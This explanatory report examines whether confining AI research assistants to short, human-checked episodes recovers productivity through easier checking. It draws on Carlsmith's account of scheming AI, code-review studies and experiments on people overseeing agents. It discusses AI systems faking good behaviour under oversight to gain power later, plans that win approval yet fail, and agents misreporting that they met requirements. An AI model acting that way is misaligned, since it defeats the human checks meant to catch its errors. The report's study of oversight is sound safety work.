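# Confining AI research assistants to short episodes: how much lost productivity does easier checking give back?

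## What is lost, and what is said to come back, when AI research is cut into short episodes?

Confining AI research assistants to short episodes is a proposed safety measure from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. People would give an AI system one bounded piece of work and look at the output before handing over the next piece, rather than give it a research question and collect the answer days later. Research done in pieces goes more slowly, but some of the lost productivity may come back, because somebody has to check the work in either case and a short output is plausibly easier to check than a long one.

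A short episode is a piece of AI work that starts from stated inputs, ends in an output a person can inspect, and carries nothing forward except what someone openly passes on. A long run is hours or days of AI work on one goal, with few or no human checks before the end.

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained network. An interpretability team might want to know which of a language model's internal components make it agree with users who state falsehoods, and whether the agreement stops when the team switches them off. The study would take a skilled researcher ten working days. The team could give an AI assistant the whole question and read the finished report, or it could cut the study into twenty episodes, each worth half a working day, and have a person read each output before the next episode begins. The episodes would include collecting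 the false statements, recording the network's internal activity, ranking the components, and switching off the top ten.

### What the assistants do today

An AI research assistant is a language model that can use a computer, which people in the field call an agent. It reads files, writes and runs code, starts and monitors experiments, and writes up the results, and it can pass parts of the job to other agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

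OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated that agents succeed on their own at 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. As Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) noted, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would account for part of the rise. Evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

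AI agents already do long research runs. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, describes one in which its Claude agents worked for 800 cumulative hours on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

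Agents also work much faster than the people whose hours are used to measure tasks. In one debugging job that Anthropic reports, Claude took about two hours to do what would normally take two to three days. One case is not enough to establish a rate, but at that speed an agent would finish the two-week interpretability study in seven to ten hours, and each of the twenty episodes would last half an hour or less. The length of an episode is therefore different from the time a person would need for the task, and both are different from how far an AI's goals extend.

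### Why restrict them at all

The restriction is meant to guard against scheming, in which an AI behaves well under training or oversight as a strategy for gaining power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) estimated a chance of about 25% that a model would scheme if it were goal-directed, aware of its own situation, somewhat better than human, and trained by standard methods on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks. He suggests training on shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to lower the risk.

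Carlsmith reasons that a schemer needs a goal that extends past the end of the training episode, since otherwise it has nothing to gain by biding its time. He defines the episode as the period over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If developers lengthen that period to a month, the model gets practice in reasoning about distant consequences, builds a better picture of them, and acquires habits of attention that could support a still longer-term goal. Carlsmith holds this view loosely. He also has an intuition that a model trained to care about a month is more likely than one trained on five minutes to go on to care about the indefinite future, but he says he does not know how to justify it. He points out that the basic argument against such goals applies to both five-minute and month-long episodes, because in both cases training does not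 directly reward a model for anything that happens after the episode, and it penalises the model for giving up reward for the sake of later things.

Developers can also use short episodes to give a model long-term goals. A company that wants a model to maximise profit over several years cannot wait years for each reward, so it may reward steps that an evaluator thinks will lead to that profit. Carlsmith thinks this is risky too. The evaluator's judgement is a noisier signal than the eventual outcome, and more noise makes it harder to tell which long-term goal the training has produced.

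Calling something an episode also doesn't settle what training encourages. Carlsmith imagines an agent that can, in each one-day episode, take one unit of reward for itself or pass ten units to the next day's agent. Training that counts only the current day's reward should teach it to take the one unit. When Krueger and colleagues (2020) ran a test of this kind, agents trained with one standard method did learn to keep the reward. Agents trained with another, Q-learning, sometimes learned to pass it on, and did so almost 90% of the time in two of the five cases that Carlsmith reproduces.

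All this is about training, whereas the interpretability study uses a model that has already been trained, and splitting the study into twenty episodes does not change that model's goals. But a laboratory content to use its assistants in short episodes has less reason to train them on long ones. If it instead buys a model trained for month-long projects and gives it half-day tasks, it gets the inspections but not the reduction in risk that Carlsmith had in mind.

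### Carlsmith's case for short-term goals

Carlsmith argues that a laboratory that trained only short-horizon systems could still get a large part of its alignment research done. Models can write research papers under human and AI supervision over fairly short timescales, run relatively short experiments, search a codebase for bugs, and carry out brief security tests. None of these tasks seems to require an AI with long-term goals of its own.

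Carlsmith disputes the natural objection that some important work, being both long and beyond what people can do unaided, requires a powerful AI aiming at a distant result. He thinks this overlooks the difference between producing good work and recognising it. He imagines a person who wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year, but has no idea how. An AI can work out a plan and adjust it as events unfold, but it aims only at the reward for the plan or next step it has just proposed, and it is not powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can tell a good next step from a bad one, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to propose good ones, and a year of good steps leads to the billion, even though the AI never aims at anything beyond its next reward. Carlsmith suggests thinking of it less as one agent than as a succession of agents,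 each with a very short horizon.

The same can happen in the interpretability study. The supervisor may not have thought of testing whether the suspect components are just as active when the user says something true, but she sees that the study needs this control as soon as the assistant proposes it.

How often recognition is this easy depends on the kind of research. In a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. Some work can be judged by a single number. Ordinary empirical science is judged by asking whether an experiment was well run and whether the hypothesis fits the data, while conceptual research can be checked only by thinking about it. People have a strong record of judging ordinary science and a much weaker one with conceptual questions. Most of the interpretability study is ordinary science, but the question of whether its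 findings show that the model "knows" a statement is false and agrees anyway is closer to philosophy. A supervisor may be unable to tell whether a neat paragraph on that question is right.

Trust in the author matters too. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer whose review process catches innocent bugs in an employee's code but would miss bugs hidden on purpose. That process is good enough as long as the employer has other reasons to think nobody is hiding anything. Those reasons are weaker with an AI that might be scheming, so the employer has to rely more on inspecting the output.

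There is some evidence that models can propose good next steps in research. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the suggestions. The best model's suggestion beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. This isn't a fair comparison between people and models, because Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement. It also doesn't test whether a supervisor could recognize a good step, since a supervisor who must approve a step before anyone takes it can't see how the session will turn out.

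One of four objections Carlsmith lists to his own argument is that the long-term tasks safety requires may be too hard for people even to supervise, let alone do. Eliezer Yudkowsky's favoured example is building steerable nanotechnology. Carlsmith's partial answer is that if the AI learns to win approval for plans that will not work, it will produce plans that look good and fail, rather than plans designed to help an AI take over. This is reassuring about safety but not about productivity, because checking is supposed to stop results that are plausible but wrong.

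Another objection is that developers may not have enough control over training to produce an AI with only short-term goals. If so, short episodes would still allow regular inspection, but the AI could have long-term goals.

Carlsmith also grants that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. In the interpretability study, a short script could do this by passing each episode's output straight to the next without anyone reading it. The twenty episodes would then amount to one long run, so the restriction works only as long as people keep reading the outputs.

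The remaining objection is that even if the method works, laboratories that use it may lose out to those that train long-horizon systems directly. Carlsmith calls all four concerns fair. He argues that short-horizon systems can in some cases deliver long-range results more safely, but adds that people might well train the long-horizon kind anyway. The productivity lost to short episodes bears on this last objection, because a smaller loss means a careful laboratory gives up less by using them.

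### Where the productivity goes

The apparent loss is the productivity that short episodes would lose if their outputs were no easier to check than those of long runs. In the interpretability study, some of this loss comes from set-up, because the assistant must load the model and the data and read its instructions twenty times instead of once. An agent starting the twelfth episode also has only the context that somebody chose to hand on, whereas an agent deep into a long run can still use an odd early measurement that it never wrote up. A person must then decide what each next piece should be, write the handover, and fit twenty outputs into one argument. Finally, some tasks do not fit into short episodes at all.

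Repeated set-up uses mostly machine time, while joining uses people's time. The supply of machine time is growing fast. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The supply of people's time is not growing in the same way, so an hour of it is worth more. If an episode takes the assistant less than half an hour, the team may well spend longer preparing and reading it than the assistant spends on the work.

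### What is said to come back

The counter-argument is that short outputs are easier to check, contrary to the assumption in the definition of the apparent loss. Checking is the human work of deciding whether an output is sound, including detecting and locating errors, and laboratories already do a lot of it. Infobae reported that some OpenAI researchers described part of what agents produce as "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Easier checking would therefore save human time at the stage where it is scarcest.

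The counter-argument consists of three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. Checking is cheaper. A person can read the ranking of components against the recorded activity and say whether it is right, without holding two weeks of decisions in her head.
2. Reproduction is easier. To reproduce a finding is to run the work again from its recorded inputs and get the same result, and an episode that starts from stated inputs has, by its definition, a record of them. A colleague can repeat the switching-off test alone and leave the other nineteen episodes as they are.
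3. Attribution is easier. To attribute a result or an error is to establish which step, agent or instruction caused it. If the components turn out to be the wrong ones, the team can go back through the outputs to the first that contains the mistake.

These are said to lead to fewer undetected errors, meaning mistakes that pass checking and that people then rely on. But that depends on how the team uses the time it saves. Suppose that reading twenty short outputs takes half as long as reading one long report with the same care. The team will catch more errors if it uses the saved time to read more closely, but only about as many as before if it uses that time for other work. Checking each piece correctly also doesn't guarantee that the pieces fit together.

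The recovered share is the fraction of the apparent loss that easier checking gives back. If splitting the work into episodes would otherwise delay the team by five days and easier checking saves two, the recovered share is two fifths. The share exceeds one if checking the long run would have taken so long that the team finishes sooner with twenty episodes, even after setting them up and joining their outputs. It is negative if the pieces are harder to check than the whole, as they might be when the reader has to reorient herself twenty times and keeps reopening the sixth output to understand the fifteenth.

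## Does an output get harder to check as it gets longer?

Cutting a study into short episodes saves checking time only if checking time grows faster than in proportion to length. Suppose checking an output of length N takes time proportional to N^k. Checking it as n equal pieces then takes time proportional to n × (N/n)^k, which is n^(1−k) times as long as checking it whole. If k is 1, the twenty pieces of the interpretability study take exactly as long to check as a single report. If k is 1.1, they take 74% of the time, and if k is 1.5, only 22%.

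The supervisor must also remind herself where the study stands each time she picks up a new output. If a single report would take her ten hours to check and k is 1.1, checking it in twenty pieces saves about two and a half hours, but she loses all of that if each reminder takes eight minutes. Nobody seems to have measured k for research outputs. The argument that k is above 1 relies on an account of what checking involves and on evidence from code review and people checking the work of AI agents.

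### Why the cost could grow faster than length

A reader can't tell whether a step was right until she knows what it was for. In the interpretability study, a line of code that drops a tenth of the false statements may sensibly remove duplicates, or it may be a mistake that spoils the ranking of components. To find out which, she has to reconstruct the assistant's reasoning, which may depend on something it did much earlier.

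If a study has a hundred steps and any of them might depend on any earlier one, a reader who compares every step with all those before it has 4,950 pairs to check. If she splits the study into twenty episodes of five steps each and compares steps only within each episode, she has 200. Real studies have far fewer links than this, but the saving still comes mostly from skipping comparisons between episodes, so she would miss a mistake in how the episodes fit together.

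Longer outputs are also harder to check because readers forget earlier details and get tired. When page thirty of a report relies on a choice explained on page four, a reader who has forgotten the choice can spend time looking it up or read on and risk missing an error. A tired reader is more likely to read on. A longer output can therefore be harder to check without taking more time, because the reader checks it less carefully.

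The fullest argument about rebuilding is in Feng and Liu's *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026). Vibe researching is their name for work in which a researcher gives directions in ordinary language and AI agents do most of the execution. They argue that reviewing a 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the writer comes to understand the logic while writing. The reviewer has to work out what the script is meant to compute, trace each step against that, and decide whether each departure is a harmless variation or a real error. The effort grows with the script's length and the depth of inference in it, since a reader who skips a layer of reasoning can miss errors that build on one another. They call this asymmetry structural, meaning it comes from delegating the work and would not disappear with better models.

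Most of this is argument. Feng and Liu say their claims come from observed practice and analysis, and they list how much work checking takes among the things researchers still need to measure. They cite experiments for one step, the claim that a person and an AI together outperform either alone only when the person can judge when to rely on the AI. There is also evidence that reviewers struggle to recover an author's reasons. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) reports that missing rationale and context remain the main difficulty for code reviewers.

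However, none of this shows that difficulty grows faster than length. Feng and Liu mainly argue that checking an output takes about as much work as producing it, which could be true with k equal to 1. Their argument supports a higher k only if longer outputs also contain deeper reasoning. A reader can check a table of five hundred independent measurements row by row, but may need an afternoon to check a one-page derivation. Long runs probably do produce deeper outputs, because an agent that works for days keeps building on its own earlier results.

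The argument need not conflict with Carlsmith's point that people can often recognise a good step they would not have thought of, because the two concern different judgements. The supervisor can see at once that a control experiment is worth running and still need an hour to confirm that the assistant's code ran it properly.

### Reviewers pay less attention to later files

Code review offers better data than research does, because programmers on many software teams read each other's code before using it and keep a record of their comments. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, which may alter one file or dozens. A reviewer reads the altered files, comments on some of them, and accepts the change or asks for revisions. GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's shared code, lists the files alphabetically, so some files come last only because of their names.

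Enrico Fregnan and colleagues tested whether file order affects code review in *First Come First Served* (2022). They planted two unrelated defects in two different files, recruited 106 people to review the code online, and swapped the order of the files for some of them. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. The odds are the chance of finding the defect divided by the chance of missing it, so if 60% of reviewers found it when its file came first, about 35% would find it when the file came last. File order made no difference to whether reviewers found the other defect.

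Because only the position changed, the experiment is good evidence that a late position can cause a reviewer to miss a defect, at least for some kinds of defect. It is weaker evidence about length, because everyone had the same amount of code to read. A longer output has more late places, but the experiment doesn't show whether readers miss more defects per page. The same researchers also looked at 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that earlier files received more comments, even after accounting for differences such as the number of lines added.

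In a much larger study, *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) tracked what happened to files after review. They collected 330,343 accepted pull requests from 182 projects. Each pull request changed at least two files, and files appeared 756,814 times in total. (They cite the earlier experiment as showing that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be found, but leave out the defect that position did not affect.) For each file, they recorded its place in the list, the number of files in the change, the comments it received, and whether the next change to that file was a bug fix. They identified bug fixes by words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash" in the programmers' descriptions. If the next change to a file was a fix, they counted the reviewer as having missed a bug in that file.

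Each additional file in a change lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to a fall of about 60% over ten additional files. Reviewers may be spreading limited attention over more files, but the drop doesn't show that they read less carefully. A reviewer who finds five things to comment on in every change will comment on a smaller share of the files when the change is larger. Files that later needed a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, probably because reviewers notice which files are risky and comment on them without catching everything that is wrong.

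The share of files that later needed a fix rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in position 30, but the overall effect was very small. Files that needed a fix were on average in position 8.95, and the others in position 8.58. The correlation between position and later fixes was 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because later fixes are a rough measure of missed bugs. Still, these results give little support to the idea that reviewers miss far more near the end of a long change.

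### Outputs can be too small to judge

Rahman and colleagues' finding about size goes against the simple claim that shorter is better. More than 60% of the files in two- or three-file changes later needed a fix, compared with 35.1% in ten-file changes and more than 59% in changes of twenty or more files. On these figures, a team that split its largest changes into two-file changes would gain nothing and might do slightly worse. The study left out single-file changes, so its data do not cover the smallest outputs.

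Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers of very small changes lack context. A reviewer may read two changed files in a few minutes but have no way of knowing that a third, unchanged file depends on the old behaviour. Larger changes show more of the surrounding code, until there is too much to take in. They think it matters more whether the files make sense as a unit than how many there are, and they don't recommend ten files as a target.

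Reviewers' comments offer some independent support for this explanation. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 comments on pull requests written by AI agents and checked whether each one named something that already existed elsewhere in the project. For example, one reviewer of a documentation change recommended mentioning a more commonly used function, defined in a file the agent had not touched. About 6.5% of comments named something of this kind, which is probably an underestimate because the automatic method misses many of them. The odds that a comment did so were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project, and pull requests written by people showed a similar pattern.

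Farrag measured the size of the project, not the change, so this doesn't directly test Rahman's explanation. It does show that reviewers sometimes judge a change by things outside it, and do so more often when the change is a smaller part of the project. Farrag also cites Bosu and colleagues (2015), who found that the share of useful comments falls as a change touches more files, so lack of context can't be the only thing that matters.

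The interpretability study could have the same problem. In the sixth episode, the assistant hands over a ranking of components, and the supervisor confirms that it matches the recorded activity. But if all the false statements collected in the first episode were about geography, the ranking may show which components respond to place names, and the supervisor couldn't tell this from the sixth output. The team could attach the list of statements, the reasons for choosing them and a summary of the earlier decisions. This would help, but it would make the output longer to read. The best length also depends on how quickly errors build up between checks.

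### Why the code-review figures don't establish cause

Rahman and colleagues used observational data, in which nobody randomly assigned files to positions or set the size of changes. A two-file change may be an urgent repair to a part of the program that breaks often and is likely to need another repair soon, however well anyone reviews it. A ten-file change may more often be a planned addition. If so, the low rate at ten files would reflect the kind of work and not the ease of checking it. Rahman and colleagues did not control for how complex the files were, how often people changed them, or how closely they were tied to other files, all of which help to predict faults.

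Comparing files by position also has problems. Only changes with at least thirty files have a thirtieth file, so the figures of 56.7% and 61.5% describe different mixtures of changes. Alphabetical order is not random, because files with early names may tend to be the shared core of a program. Reviewers can also read files out of order, and many of the 1,355 developers in an earlier survey by the same group said that they do.

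The measure of missed bugs is also loose, labelling 57% of all the files as having had one. A fix may repair a fault that long predates the review, or meet a requirement that nobody had thought of at the time. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues avoids these problems for position, but there is no matching experiment for size, which matters most to the argument for short episodes.

### People checking an agent's record of steps

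Code reviewers usually look at a finished change, but the supervisor of an AI agent can also look at how the agent arrived at its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

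In the first study, participants ran everyday tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them went on to get the right answer. Another participant read in the record that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held two. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and some doubted what the agent was doing but chose not to investigate.

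The researchers then tried three shorter ways of presenting the record. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A short text explained the answer, with links to the relevant screenshots. A checklist gave the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist took longest, at nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. The researchers tested each format on different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

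People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This fits Feng and Liu's account of how checking goes wrong. The participants had found the plan sensible, but the mistake was in how the agent carried out one of the steps. A flowchart makes such a mistake easy to miss because it shows the plan clearly but leaves out most of the detail. Shortening a record by removing the parts where errors occur does not necessarily make it easier to check.

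For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked the checklist to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half wrong, using the ordinary record for four and the new display for four. With the new display, they took 230 seconds on average to catch a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the ordinary record. Their overall accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 72.9%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers.

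Participants' confidence rose most when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 out of 7 with the old display to 4.8 with the new one. The samples are too small for precise estimates. The range of plausible values for the gain in speed includes zero, and the range for this rise in confidence only just excludes it.

The way the researchers made the display may explain these effects. They prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside it. The links took participants straight to the evidence the agent had relied on, which saved them searching but did not make errors the agent had missed any easier to see. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to settle, such as the arithmetic,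 and miss errors elsewhere. The researchers also suggest that accuracy may have been similar because participants could use the browser to redo the task themselves, whichever display they had.

Participants had about five minutes for each answer, but with the new display they took less than four on average. They could have used the remaining time to look for more errors, but most seem to have felt that they had finished. If a supervisor reacts to short outputs in the same way, the team will save some of her time, but no fewer errors will go undetected, and the team may rely more heavily on those that remain.

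### From code changes to research

The agent tasks in these studies were short, and people still missed nearly half of the wrong answers in the last study, so keeping tasks short is clearly not enough to make checking reliable. But the researchers did not compare short records with long ones, and people might have done even worse with the record of a run lasting several days. The tasks in the later studies also had answers that the researchers could mark as right or wrong. Research is more like the first study, where participants could change the task as they went along and several revised what they wanted after seeing part of the result.

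The evidence about code covers larger outputs, but none nearly as large as those of a long run. The largest change that Rahman and colleagues found had 73 files. Anthropic's agents worked for 800 cumulative hours on one problem, and no supervisor would read everything they produced. At that length, her never opening most of the material is a greater danger than her attention fading towards the end. This probably makes the case for short episodes stronger than the code-review figures suggest, though it is an inference from one kind of reading to another. It also assumes that she reads twenty separate outputs with fresh attention, but she may tire over a long queue of outputs much as she would over a long list of files.

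Code reviewers also have help that reviewers of research may lack. Programmers can run tests, and a bad change often causes a visible failure that somebody repairs. False statements in research may never cause anything to fail. It also matters whether a person or an AI wrote the work. Rahman and colleagues did not separate AI-written changes from human-written ones, and Fregnan and colleagues ran their experiment before coding agents were widely used. Kamalı and colleagues report that contributions written with AI need more rounds of review than those written by people. Feng and Liu add that AI systems write fluently whether or not the underlying work is sound, so readers lose the signs of haste that used to show them where to look more closely.

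Feng and Liu propose comparing four ways of doing the same research tasks, from no use of language models to almost no human involvement, and measuring time, quality and factual errors. That would help settle whether delegating research is worthwhile, but it wouldn't show the effect of length. To measure that, someone would have to plant errors in a study, give it to some readers as a single report and to others as the twenty outputs, with the same errors in both, and record how long each group took and how many errors it found.

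## How often should a person check an AI's work?

Frequent checks could save time even if short outputs are no easier to read, page for page, than long ones. If the supervisor of the interpretability study discovers on the second day that the list of false statements is flawed, the team repeats two days of work, whereas it may have to repeat all ten if she discovers the flaw on the tenth day. Requiring short episodes forces a checkpoint at the end of each one, meaning a planned point at which a person checks the work before it continues. Whether this saves time overall depends on how often the AI makes mistakes and how long each check takes.

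### A simple model

In a simple model, an AI works in episodes of n steps. Each step costs 1 unit and is right with probability p, independently of the others. A person checks each finished episode at a cost of c and never misses an error. If there is an error, the AI redoes the whole episode.

An episode comes out right with probability p^n, so the AI needs 1/p^n attempts on average. Each attempt costs n + c, and the team ends up with n sound steps. The cost per sound step is therefore:

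(n + c) / (n × p^n)

Longer episodes spread the effort of a check, c, over more steps, but they are more likely to fail. The best length, n, satisfies n² + cn = c/λ, where λ is −ln p. When errors are rare, λ is almost the same as the error rate, 1 − p, and cn is small compared with n², so the best length is roughly the square root of c/(1 − p).

If a check costs as much as five steps, the results are:

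| Episode length | Cost per sound step if 98% of steps are right | Cost per sound step if 99.8% of steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 2.21 | 2.02 |
| Best length | 1.80 (13 steps) | 1.22 (47 steps) |
| 100 steps | 7.92 | 1.28 |

Capping episodes at five steps costs less than a third as much as one 100-step run with the less reliable AI, but over 50% more with the more reliable one. The two approaches cost the same when the AI gets about 99.3% of steps right.

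The cap also gets worse relative to the best episode length as the AI improves. It costs 23% more when 98% of steps are right and 66% more when 99.8% are. A laboratory that caps episodes because it worries about scheming can't necessarily relax the cap when its AI makes fewer mistakes, so it loses more productivity by keeping it.

The exact length matters less. At 98%, any length from 8 to 20 steps costs within about 6% of the minimum.

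The cost of a check matters more, and the model simplifies it by using the same c for every episode length. If the supervisor also needs one unit to read each step, on top of the fixed five, the best length at 98% falls from 13 steps to 10. However, checks use a person's time and steps mostly use a machine's. If the team values her time four times as highly as the machine's, c rises from 5 to 20 and the best length becomes 23 steps. The five-step cap then costs 5.53 units per sound step, compared with 2.98 at the best length.

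### The same problem in supercomputing

Engineers who run supercomputers have used a similar rule since the 1970s. A calculation spread over thousands of processors is likely to crash before it finishes, so the program regularly saves its state and restarts from the latest copy after a crash. *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, derives the standard rule for how often to save, the Young/Daly formula. If saving takes C hours and crashes come every μ hours on average, a program that saves after every W hours of work loses about C/W of its time to saving and W/(2μ) to repeating lost work. The total loss is smallest when W is the square root of 2μC.

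The 2 is there because the operators notice a crash at once, and on average it comes halfway between two saves, so the program has to repeat W/2 hours of work. In the AI model, nobody notices an error until the check, and the AI repeats the whole episode, so there is no 2. *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to the case of checking an AI's work. It extends the formula to errors that corrupt a calculation without stopping it, by adding a verification before each save.

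Checking and saving don't have to happen together, though. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) looked at a system that takes ten minutes to save and twenty seconds to verify. Adding verifications between saves at first reduced the wasted time, because the system caught errors sooner, but adding more increased it again, because the verifications took time too.

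In AI research, saving is usually faster than checking, since copying the files takes seconds and a person's check may take an hour. Aupy and colleagues also covered this case. When a check made after several saves finds an error, the system goes back through its saved copies, checking each until it reaches a sound one, and repeats only the work done since that copy was saved. With checking taking 100 seconds and saving taking six, it was best to check at every third save, although this gained little. A research team that keeps copies could likewise avoid redoing a whole episode.

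### A model based on how people correct agents

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use AI agents for five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants first checked the final result. If it was wrong, they usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid that step and everything after it. They rarely made the agent start the whole task again. Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end.

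Zhou and colleagues used this pattern of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing to work out when a person should check. Suppose she has already verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time she still needs to finish the task is:

T[i, j] = confirm(j) + P(no error) × V(j) + the sum, for each step m from i+1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

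V(i) is the expected time from step i if she chooses the best next checkpoint, so it is the smallest value of T[i, j] over all possible checkpoints j. She always spends time confirming step j. If there is no error, she continues from j. If the first error is at step m, she examines the steps up to m, explains the correction, waits for the agent to redo steps m to j, and continues with everything before m verified. Because she always checks after the last step, a computer can find the best checkpoints by working backwards from there.

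Steps can differ in how reliable they are and how long they take. In a five-step example, the agent's chances of getting each step right are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming, diagnosing or redoing a step takes one unit of time. In the schedule that Zhou and colleagues give, a person who has verified step 1 should check again after steps 2, 3 and 5. The checks are closer together near the unreliable steps. (Working through the printed equation by hand gives a slightly different answer, in which she goes straight from step 2 to step 5.)

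Their simulations show the same effect of reliability as the simple model. For a 16-step image-editing task, it is best to check after nearly every step when the agent gets at most 70% of steps right, and only once, at the end, when it gets 99% right. When they simulated checks at random points, too few or too many checks made the task take longer, but random checks at about the right frequency did almost as well as the best schedule.

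### Testing the model with people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The researchers planted the errors and set how long the agents took. Each participant did every kind of task under both schedules, with an error at the same point each time.

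The intermediate checks reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229, a saving of 13.54%. When the error came early, participants saved about 29%. They saved about 2% when it came in the middle, and took 4.5% longer when it came late. Afterwards, 81% of participants said they preferred the intermediate checks.

This is good evidence that checking earlier can shorten a task, but most of the saving was in waiting time. Each intermediate check was 38% quicker than a check at the end, because participants only had to think about the most recent steps, but there were more checks, so participants spent more time confirming in total. They spent 17% less time diagnosing errors, which saved only about four seconds because diagnosis took about 22 seconds per task on average. Almost all of the 36 seconds saved must therefore have come from the agent redoing less work. A research supervisor could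 do something else while an agent reruns an experiment, so her workload might hardly change. It could increase if she has to interrupt other work for each check.

The main comparison also used only trials with a planted error. At the error rates that Zhou and colleagues used to choose their checkpoints, about a third of tasks would contain no error, and intermediate checks would only slow those down. But a real task can contain several errors. The simulated tasks took only minutes, so the 13.54% can't be used to estimate the time saved in a two-week study.

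### Research doesn't always have a clear right answer

Zhou and colleagues limit their model to tasks with a clear distinction between right and wrong. Even in their first study, some participants couldn't decide whether an agent had made a mistake by booking a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. Research has many choices like this. In the interpretability study, a supervisor can check that the assistant switched off the right ten components but may not be able to tell whether ten was the right number.

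In such cases, an early check is partly a way to find out what the person wants. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) models an agent that has incomplete information about its supervisor's wishes and whose work drifts further from those wishes with each step since the last review. For a given number of reviews, even spacing is best if a late review takes no more effort than an early one. If the effort rises because the supervisor has to read the whole draft each time, the reviews should be close together at first and then further apart. If the effort rises very steeply, all the reviews should come at the start.

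Luo and Ding tested different schedules of three reviews on a language model that wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers in ten stages. Another language model played the human reviewer. The sections scored 3.9 out of 10 on average without reviews and between 4.9 and 5.1 with them, and the differences between schedules were too small to be reliable. Reviews after stages seven, eight and nine required about three and a half times as much reading as reviews after the first three stages.

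Timing also affected quality in a second test, on ten web pages. Pages reviewed after stages one, three and six scored 7.7, while those reviewed after stages seven, eight and nine scored 6.6. But pages reviewed after the first three stages scored only 6.2, so more early reviews are not always better. In the first test, the simulated reviewer could see the published section, whereas a research supervisor has no finished answer to compare the work with.

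The interpretability team would probably benefit from an early check on what counts as agreeing with a false statement. The supervisor could space the remaining checks evenly if she can assess each later output without rereading the earlier ones. If she has to reread them, each check will take longer than the last, as it does for the reader of a growing draft.

### Imperfect checks and errors that don't spread

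The simple model and Zhou and colleagues' model both assume that a check always catches an error. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught only 13 of 24 wrong answers. If the supervisor in the simple model caught errors at the same rate, with 98% of steps right and 13-step episodes, about one in eight episodes she accepted would contain an error. The time per accepted step would also fall from 1.80 to 1.58 because the AI would redo less work, so a team that measured only its speed would conclude that poor checking had made it more productive.

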